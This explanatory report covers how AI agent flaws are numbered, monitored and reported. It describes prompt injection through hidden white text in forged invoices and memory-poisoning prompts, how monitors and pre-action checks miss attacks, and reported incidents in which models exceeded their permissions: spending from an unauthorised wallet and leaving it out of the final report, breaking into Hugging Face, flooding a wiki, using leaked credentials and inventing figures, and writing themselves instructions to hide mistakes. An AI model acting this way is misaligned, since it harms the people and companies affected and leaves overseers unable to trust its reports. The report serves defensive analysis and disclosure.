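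Most agent flaws that let an attacker steal money or data could probably stay in the CVE system, if CNAs assign numbers to flaws in hosted services and give dates where there are no version numbers. A separate catalogue would be more useful for attack methods that work across many models and for harmful mistakes that involve no attacker. Its entries could link to related CVEs.

### AI companies start numbering their own flaws

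In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages vulnerability coordination at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. OpenAI was already a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and Anthropic became one on 28 July, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Anthropic's scope covers services as well as software, so it could assign CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted agents, but this scope doesn't require it to number every flaw it fixes on its servers.

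A CNA gets the first chance to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products and can have a number ready on the day of disclosure. It is also the first to decide whether a finding is a vulnerability, which is a conflict of interest. For example, Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report, while Cursor published a CVE for the same weakness in its own agent. Other software makers have the same conflict, but unlike agent developers, they have had decades to agree on what counts as a vulnerability.

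The rules limit this power somewhat. Other CNAs should agree when a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, but this rule doesn't apply when a supplier denies one. A CNA also loses its right to go first if researchers must accept terms that restrict publication to request a number from it, and they can then go to another CNA.

Another gap in OpenAI's policy is that it covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security work, so a serious flaw that its own staff find may never get a CVE number. Customers running an old version are exposed to the flaw regardless of who found it. GitLab did assign a number to the flaw its employee found.

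### A pilot for flaws that AI finds

The CVE Program is also running a pilot for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. This is separate from assigning CVE numbers to flaws in agents, but the two are easily confused because they involve the same companies.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 findings, some without outside review, to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629. Many of the reports may be recent, but finding flaws is clearly much faster than fixing them.

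The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for a six-month trial. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate each finding, and suggest a fix where feasible. They may not assign a number to a flaw if the software's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and they may assign a number and publish the record themselves after 72 hours if no one else has. The 72 hours seem to limit the wait for a number, not the time for repair, because participants must also coordinate disclosure of all but minor flaws and avoid exposing users before a fix exists.

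A participant therefore couldn't use the pilot to assign a CVE number to a flaw in a competitor's agent if the competitor was a CNA. For example, if Anthropic's models found a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI would decide whether to assign it a number.

The board says the pilot works within the existing rules, but on 19 August it decided to set up a small group to review duplicate findings, credit and the limits of each CNA's scope (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Duplicates could easily occur, for example if two companies' models find the same flaw in the same week.

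### Less checking in the US database

NIST used to try to analyse every CVE. In April NIST (2026) announced that it would add details only to those that meet certain criteria, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones appeared that year. It also stopped trying to clear its backlog, and most unprocessed CVEs from before March 2026 now have the status "Not Scheduled", although NIST still gives priority to those on the exploited list.

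Other CVEs stay in the database with the label "lowest priority". NIST reasons that these flaws may be serious for the systems they affect but don't pose the same systemic risk. A flaw in a small firm's invoice assistant would probably get this label, even if it let thieves empty every user's accounts. Anyone can email NIST to ask for more detail on a CVE, but they first have to notice that it matters.

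NIST will also no longer routinely provide its own severity score when the CNA has already given one. For an agent flaw, the only score will often come from the company that made the agent. A second score would be useful because analysts often disagree about severity.

CISA still adds a short assessment to many records, covering whether there are signs of exploitation, whether attackers could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. It added one within 15 minutes for the Amazon flaw and about a day for the GitLab flaw. These assessments help readers judge how urgent a flaw is, but they don't cover whether the CNA listed the right products or versions.

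In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for improving CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

Better data is becoming urgent because a CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw exists. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository. An AI system had invented 54 of them, yet they reached the NVD, and one of the 55 had the maximum severity score of 10. A person investigating one of the fake flaws might soon discover that it was fictional, but a coding agent told to fix every listed flaw might change working code instead.

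## Finding attacks in usage records

A fraudster who sends forged invoices won't report the flaw that makes them work, and the victims may take weeks to notice. The developer can look for such attacks by searching its telemetry, the records it keeps of live use. They are hard to find because nearly all of these records describe harmless work, and a hijacked agent often appears to be doing its job.

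### What a developer can record

The loop that runs an agent already gathers most of the useful records into each new prompt, so the developer only has to save them. Approvals and bank responses may come from other software, and then someone has to link them to the right session. The table shows what the records would contain if the invoice assistant paid a forged invoice.

| Record | Contents in this case | What staff can learn |
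|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | A request to pay this week's invoices | What the user authorised |
| Retrieved text | The forged invoice, including any white text | How the attack worked |
| Tool call | A payment order with an amount and an account number | What the agent tried to do |
| Approval | The confirmation message and the user's answer | Whether the user had a fair chance to stop the payment |
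| Result | The bank's acceptance or refusal | Whether money left the account |

Staff usually need several of these records to recognise an attack. A payment to a new account is normal when a supplier has changed banks, and a strange passage in an invoice does no harm if the agent ignores it.

Staff looking for attacks may also need records from more than one session. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads hidden instructions in a shared document but doesn't act on them until days later, when a message in an unrelated conversation triggers them. Staff who read only the later conversation would see the harm but not the document that caused it.

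### From a flag to a repair

A popular agent has too many sessions for people to read them all, so developers search them with software first. A simple rule can flag every payment to an account the supplier hasn't used before. A language model can also read each session and flag actions that the user doesn't seem to have asked for. A person then reviews the flagged sessions.

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a forged invoice redirected one payment. Staff can then search all payments since 1 March, when the assistant gained its payment tool, for the same account number. This can find victims that the monitor missed, because matching an account number doesn't require recognising an attack. Searching for the invoice's wording would also find customers whose assistants read the invoice but paid the right account, which would help staff estimate how often the attack works.

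The developer can block payments to the fraudster's account within minutes. The fraudster can open another account, so the block mainly gives engineers time to build a confirmation step. Staff should keep watching for attacks after that step is in place, since the next forged invoice may work differently.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose, as another invented example, that people use an agent for 10 million sessions a day and attackers hijack 100 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones:

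90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 marks a real attack, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly. At five minutes per flag, review would take about 840 hours a day, the full-time work of 105 people. The table shows the effect different improvements would have.

| Monitor | Flags a day | Real cases flagged | Hijacks missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
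| Original | 10,090 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Catches every hijack | 10,100 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Makes a tenth as many false flags | 1,090 | 90 | 10 | 8% |
| Original, followed by a second check | 181 | 81 | 19 | 45% |

Catching every hijack would help ten more victims but wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms for reviewers. A second check can often reduce that number cheaply, because a slow and expensive model only has to read the 10,090 flagged sessions instead of all 10 million. The last row assumes that this model rejects 99% of the false flags and mistakenly rejects 10% of the real ones. Two people could review the remaining sessions, but the number of missed hijacks would nearly double.

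The result also depends on how common attacks are. If a fraudster hijacked 10,000 sessions in one day, the original monitor would flag about 9,000 of them, and nearly half of its flags would be correct. A monitor that is almost useless against isolated attacks may therefore work well against a large one.

Missed attacks are very hard to count. If there are ten among nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, a reviewer would have to read about a million sessions at random to expect to find one. A developer can instead run known attacks on test accounts and count how many the monitor catches, but the monitor may catch a smaller share of new kinds of attacks.

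### Stopping an action before it happens

A check that runs before each action can prevent the first payment, unlike a review after the session, but it has to decide quickly, and its false alarms interrupt customers. Anthropic built such a check, called auto mode, for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. One scans what the agent reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other examines riskier actions before they run and can block them.

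The second layer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that the tools returned, so planted text can't influence it directly. However, this also means it can't always trace where a detail came from. A similar check on the invoice assistant would receive an account number without the invoice that supplied it, so the developer would also need to give it a list of accounts that the customer had paid before.

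Anthropic split this layer into a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together 0.4%. But adding the slower check raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases involved agents overstepping their instructions, not attackers. The two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

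Even a 0.4% rate of false blocks adds up over a long session. The check has about an 8% chance of blocking at least one of 20 harmless actions if its errors are independent. After a block, Claude Code can try a safer route, and it turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The usual alternative is to ask the user every time, but this doesn't work well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. But their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or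 more requests, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem. The invoice assistant should therefore ask for confirmation only when an account is new. If it asks about every payment, users will probably stop looking at the numbers.

### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

OpenAI runs a monitor that can stop an agent, but may do so too late to prevent the action that caused concern. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work. It checks for signs that the agent has misinterpreted the user's instructions in cases with serious consequences, such as accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo completed actions, so if the monitor flagged the first of three payments, it might prevent only the second and third.

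The system covers OpenAI's Astra models in ChatGPT, in the coding agent Codex and in the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the models, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. API coverage depends on how a customer's program sends its requests. The system can stop conversations in the Responses API if the program uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction, three ways of carrying a conversation from one request to the next. These let the system recognise a later request as part of a conversation it is stopping. According to the developer documentation, the system also monitors other Responses API requests but can only send alerts about them. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, where other safety checks apply. A firm building a payment agent therefore needs to know which of these its program uses before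 relying on the system.

A ChatGPT user whose conversation has paused can read the findings and, in some cases, let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and may pause the conversation again. In the API, a stopped conversation can't resume. OpenAI advises API customers not to let their programs retry automatically, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended task. Customers can arrange to receive alerts, but these give at most a category of concern, not a transcript, so a customer needs its own record of what the agent did to investigate.

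OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and recommends human approval for consequential actions. It doesn't give a rate for either error, so customers can't estimate how many of their alerts will identify real problems.

A forged invoice would be hard for this monitor to catch. The user asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, and the agent's reasoning may show an honest attempt to do so. If the monitor's model also mistakes the forged invoice for a real one, it will not flag the payment. A rule that flags new account numbers would be more reliable here.

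### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more figures about the agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a separate monitor, built with the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads whole sessions after they end, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. It assigns a category and severity to anything suspicious and alerts staff. The latest version finishes its review within 30 minutes of a session ending.

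In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Even if there were only 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. The team would see about seven of these alerts a day, which even a small team could easily review.

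The low number doesn't prove that the monitor misses little. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. In other work, OpenAI used AI reviewers on millions of conversations and found some problems that users appeared not to have noticed. The company acknowledged in March that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many problems the internal monitor misses in real use.

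The monitor also left out less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. That could be nearly 20,000 of the 20 million runs. These unusual setups may be riskier than average because they may lack the standard safeguards.

### A test wallet and a 91-day delay

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. No attacker was involved. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that staff had asked the model to update a trading app and get the code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. This required a fee in test tokens, which have little real-world value. The model failed to get free tokens, so it searched for accounts it could open with publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens and paid the fee from it.

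In its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then decided that the public phrase and the tokens' lack of cash value made the spending acceptable. In its final report, it wrote that the code was running but left out how it had paid.

OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, while auditing earlier runs. It published an account on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says Research Model Used a Wallet Without Permission on Sepolia* (2026), and included the case in its public list of incidents. In the account, OpenAI doesn't identify the wallet's owner or say whether it informed or repaid them.

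The case is good evidence that a developer can hold a complete record of a problem for months without noticing it, though it is weak evidence about how often agents misuse money. The model had discussed permission in its reasoning, which should have made the case easier to spot than one in which an agent believed a forged invoice.

This is a little surprising because OpenAI had described a monitor that reported within 30 minutes three months earlier. The research model may have run outside the standard deployments the monitor covered, or the monitor may have processed the session and failed to flag it. OpenAI has since said that its monitoring processes all traffic and alerts security staff if a model goes online without permission, so a gap in coverage is the more likely explanation. The company also added controls to block internet access in similar situations.

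If forged invoices cost the assistant's customers $1,000 a day, a 91-day delay would cost them $91,000 before anyone started on a repair.

### Injections seen in live use

Developers have published more about attacks in tests than about attacks on real customers. For example, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Even if the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and other attacks may work better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that one researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time.

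Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These figures cover harmful actions from any cause and only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how many of the actions involved planted text or how common such harm is across all sessions.

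In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all meant to influence what AI assistants remember. Many were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. The senders were real businesses promoting themselves, but a similar prompt could do harm if it persuaded a payment agent to trust a fraudulent supplier.

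Google searched the public web instead, and in April it described scans of an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, Google's Gemini model classified each match by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. Much of the rest was pranks, attempts at self-promotion or instructions for AI agents to stay away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the attacks were mostly crude. The archive leaves out most social media, and a web scan can't find attacks sent by email, such as a forged invoice.

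Hidden instructions alone are poor evidence of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI and found that developers mainly used it to direct their own agents. A monitor that flagged all such text would mostly flag people doing legitimate work.

The most alarming figures come from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), which says that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of all the prompts observed. Check Point, a security company, collected the data through its own AI security product and benefits commercially if customers think the threat is growing. A new mix of customers or a more sensitive detector could also explain part of the rise. Longer prompts are typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages, so Check Point infers that prompt injection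 is becoming more common, but some of these prompts could be jailbreaks that users pasted in themselves.

If a detector flagged attacks in 1% of the 10 million daily sessions in the invented example, it would report 100,000 a day, a thousand times the number of hijacks assumed there. Both numbers could be right, since most attempts may fail. But if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of those detections would be false alarms. Like Google's and Microsoft's figures, Check Point's don't show how many agents obeyed the planted text.

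### Privacy and agents on customers' machines

False flags take up the developer's staff time and also take away some of customers' privacy. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless sessions a day, and an invoice assistant's sessions would contain other people's business mail. A second automated check reduces both the intrusion and the workload. Reviewers could also start with only the payment details and the passage that caused the flag, and request the rest when they need it.

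Another approach is to study conversations in groups. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to do this, in which AI models analyse conversations and report overall patterns of use. According to *What LLM Users Want*, the system revealed groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety filter had wrongly flagged or missed. A related system, Anthropic Insights, gives outside researchers descriptions of groups and the number of conversations in each, but Anthropic says it never outputs the conversations themselves. These methods are useful for finding common problems, but a hundred different hijacks scattered among 10 million sessions might never form a noticeable group, and a summary lacks the detail needed to trace a redirected payment.

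Some customers have a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI, under which the company doesn't store their content. The monitor can still end their conversations, but OpenAI can't explain why in detail afterwards. It also has no stored content from these customers to search when it learns of a new attack, so they have to keep their own records.

How long usage records are kept also matters. Microsoft published searches that its business customers can run to find links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". The searches cover a week by default and at most 30 days, so an audit 91 days after an attack, like the one that uncovered the wallet incident, would find nothing with them. Keeping records longer gives thieves more to steal, but a payment agent's developer could limit that risk by deleting the full text of emails after a month and keeping account numbers, approvals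 and payment results for a year.

An agent that runs on a customer's computer may still use a model on the developer's servers. The developer then receives the text that the agent sends to the model, but not necessarily a record of what other programs on the computer do afterwards. If the model also runs on the customer's computer, the developer may receive nothing. A firm that runs its invoice assistant this way has to do its own monitoring. It could start by comparing every new account number in its bank statement with the one the supplier has confirmed by phone.

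## Recording incidents and reporting them to the authorities

When an agent does harm, developers, banks and regulators who weren't there depend on a written report to learn from it. The report has to describe the whole series of steps the agent took, because the harmful action usually comes late in the series and the agent may never repeat the steps in the same order.

### What a useful report contains

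In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a list of what to record when someone attacks an agent. Two lead authors compared official definitions of AI systems and AI agents, then consulted 23 experts from universities and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. The experts appear to be the paper's other co-authors, and each contributed only on their own speciality, so the list is a joint proposal rather than a survey of the field.

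The proposal has 17 fields in three groups. One group covers the agent's path to the incident, including its messages with the user, its written reasoning, the data it read or changed, and how much it could do without approval. Another covers its tools, its identity and permissions, and who gave it the task. The last covers any other agents that took part and the messages between them.

Several fields require both the design and what happened. For example, the invoice assistant's design might include a confirmation step that one customer had turned off. A report that described only the design would suggest that the customer had approved a payment they never saw.

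Ezell and colleagues published a broader framework a year earlier, which also covers failures without an attacker. They sort the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person. For each kind, they list the records that would help an investigator confirm or rule it out.

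They want every report to give the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include activity logs with sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the full logs and a history of changes to the agent, and show them to investigators on request. Pustozerova and colleagues add details that matter more in an attack, such as every change to the agent's memory, which could show that someone had tampered with the memory weeks earlier.

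Neither group has shown that investigators who use its list reach better conclusions. A full report could also be very long, and Pustozerova and colleagues do not specify which fields should be compulsory. One field is for authentication tokens, the credentials an agent uses to log in to its tools. Anyone who stole the report might be able to use them, so a developer should record an identifier for each token instead of the token itself.

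The paper separates what a developer should log from what it should disclose. It warns that an attacker could cause an incident just to make a rival reveal secrets in the report. To protect privacy, it suggests that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text. Fixed categories would suit statistics, but the developer of another payment agent would learn very little about what to test from a category like "prompt injection by email".

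### The forged invoice as an incident report

The table is a short report on a fictional theft through the invoice assistant. It combines fields from both papers with basic facts about the harm.

| Field | Entry | Could the customer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $2,000 owed to a regular supplier went to a fraudster | Yes |
| Dates | Payment on 14 April; discovery on 14 May, when the supplier sent a reminder | Yes |
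| Messages | The user asked the assistant to pay the week's invoices, and it reported three payments | Yes |
| Source of the data | An emailed invoice with a different account number in white text | Partly; the customer has the email but not the text that the assistant extracted |
| Tool use | One mailbox search and three payment orders, one to the fraudster's account | Partly; the bank statement shows only the payments |
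| Autonomy | The assistant could pay new accounts without asking, and nobody confirmed this payment | Partly; the customer knows only that no request appeared |
| Model and version | The version in use on 14 April, which the developer has since replaced | No |
| Written reasoning | The assistant treated the white text as a notice of new bank details | No |
| Other agents | None | No |
| Other victims | Four more customers paid the same account | No |

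In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the system factor is a payment tool that accepts unconfirmed account numbers, and the contextual factor is the planted text. The cognitive error is one of understanding, since the assistant noticed the text but misjudged what it was. An investigator should treat this diagnosis of the cognitive error with some caution, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it chose an action.

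The customer can prove the theft but can't show what caused it. Without the developer's records, the police and the bank would probably file the case as ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody would count it as an AI incident.

Those records may be deleted too soon. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which is how long this customer took to notice the theft. They suggest longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually.

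### Who collects incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes most of its cases from news articles. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide which to include and sort them by features such as the type of harm and the industry. Like other public incident databases, it lacks the logs that would show what caused an incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that also relies on news, but AI models write its summaries and classify each event, and they can misclassify events. The OECD defines an incident as an event that caused harm, and a hazard as one that plausibly could. Its *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* classifies the events as a hazard, citing "no indication of realized harm", even though the summary on the same page reports breaches at two companies. By contrast, the OECD's *OpenAI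 GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the deletions as an incident. Anyone counting only incidents would therefore miss that entry on the breaches.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents in confidence. Organisations submit their own cases, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with participants. This should encourage companies to report attacks they would never announce, but customers and most researchers can't see the shared cases.

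METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, collects cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, of which 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR uses a Claude model to help score each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task.

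Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who checked its work more closely. The agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the cases, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

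An attack using a forged invoice wouldn't qualify for METR's collection, because the hijacked assistant treats the invoice as part of the user's request. It probably wouldn't fit OpenAI's public list either, because that list covers misalignment. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) explains misalignment as a failure to follow human values and safety goals.

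OpenAI opened the list on 16 September with six reports, all about unreleased models or training runs. One model searched public code for leaked credentials, used one to look up earnings figures, and invented the figures it still couldn't find. Another wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. By mid-October the list had 19 entries, including one about the model that spent test tokens from someone else's wallet.

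| Collection | Who supplies cases | Who checks them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public, mostly from news | Editors | Logs and technical causes |
| OECD monitor | Software that collects news | AI models | Logs, and reliable classification |
| MITRE's scheme | Organisations, in confidence | MITRE | Public access |
| METR's collection | METR, public documents and a few companies | METR, with an AI grader | Hijacked agents, and whatever companies keep private |
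| OpenAI's list | OpenAI | OpenAI | Other developers' incidents, and outside checking |

### Why the counts are not rates

METR's collection includes 21 cases from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave, because Anthropic described more cases in enough detail for METR to use, and 13 of its 21 concern a single model. METR also left out most of the more than 100 cheating solutions it identified in its own tests and kept only the ones it considered most interesting.

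Calculating an incident rate requires a count of all the occasions on which an incident could have happened, and none of these collections has one. Suppose a database lists 10 hijacked payments in one year and 40 in the next, while the number of payments that agents make grows from one million to eight million. The number of recorded incidents has quadrupled, but the recorded rate has halved, from 10 per million payments to 5. If victims have also become twice as likely to report a theft, the true rate has fallen by three quarters.

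News coverage distorts the numbers further, because reporters are more likely to write about a famous company's agent than a small firm's, and one event can produce dozens of articles. These incident collections are still useful for showing what can happen. A developer who reads about an agent using leaked credentials can test for that the same day, even if it is rare.

### What the law requires

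Whoever runs a voluntary list chooses which cases to include, but several new laws require reports of the worst cases. The laws differ mainly in who has to report and what triggers the duty. The last column covers the theft of $2,000 through the invoice assistant.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Applies from | Would it cover the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 2 August 2026, but with the high-risk rules deferred | Almost certainly not |
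| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 August 2025 | No, unless the harm was far larger |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 | Probably, if the assistant is an installed product |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | No |
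| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. They have 10 days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not an assistant that pays invoices. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that amendments have delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

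They also point out that this duty applies only when harm occurs, so a security breach alone doesn't trigger it. EchoLeak, the flaw that exposed companies' data through Microsoft's Copilot, wouldn't have counted unless someone had used it to cause harm. Near misses don't count either.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that choose to sign the general-purpose AI code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A single $2,000 theft would hardly count as serious harm to property. A campaign that emptied thousands of accounts might, but the duty to report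 it would fall on the model's developer, who may never have heard of the small firm that built the assistant.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the best fit for an attack that uses a forged invoice. It requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their product once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. A developer that learned thieves were redirecting payments would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

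This duty applies regardless of the size of the loss. Even if the bank had stopped every payment, the duty would apply because attackers would still have exploited the flaw. A flaw that only an honest researcher had used wouldn't trigger it, nor would an assistant paying a price quotation by mistake, since no attacker was involved.

The main exception is an assistant that customers use only through a website, which the act generally doesn't cover. The act applies to products with digital elements, including any remote processing they need in order to work, so it would cover an invoice app on a customer's phone and the servers behind it. Other EU rules may still apply to a website-only service. If the attack also exposed personal data, for instance, the EU's privacy law has its own 72-hour deadline for telling the authorities.

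California's law targets much larger disasters. Developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law uses similar definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

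These laws give the invoice assistant's customers little protection. The reporting duty most likely to apply to the theft depends on whether customers use an app or a website, which doesn't affect how much they could lose. A payment agent's developer could promise in its contract to tell customers about every confirmed hijack within a day or two, whether they use the app or the website.

Most of the reporting deadlines begin only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company hasn't missed a deadline if evidence of a theft sits unread in its usage records for three months. A strict deadline could even discourage companies from looking. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to search their records, but they would then have to decide how thorough the search must be.

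### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that disclosure can happen in very different ways within one company. The two best-known incidents both occurred while the company was training or testing models. Neither involved a hijacked agent or a customer, but outsiders bore some of the consequences.

In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. In the other case, OpenAI's agents had been filling DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, with posts since mid-May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade.

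| Step | Hugging Face | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Agents begin to affect the outside site | 10–11 July | Mid-May |
| OpenAI learns of it | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters |
| First public account | Hugging Face, 16 July | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI tells those affected | 21 July | Not stated |
| OpenAI's first public account | 21 July | 5 September |

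In both cases, somebody else told the public first. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that Hugging Face described the attack in a blog post on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. During those five days, Hugging Face was responding to an attacker it couldn't identify.

OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public the day after it made the connection, but it had mishandled earlier warning signs. In late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. When a related outage led to a security investigation on 5 July, the people in charge didn't know how significant those observations were. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

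This makes it hard to decide when a legal deadline would have started. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, the EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. The late-May warnings came before the intrusion into Hugging Face, so they can't have started that deadline. But acting on them could have prevented the breach, and a system that requires reports only after serious harm would not cover them.

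OpenAI took longer to give a full explanation. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

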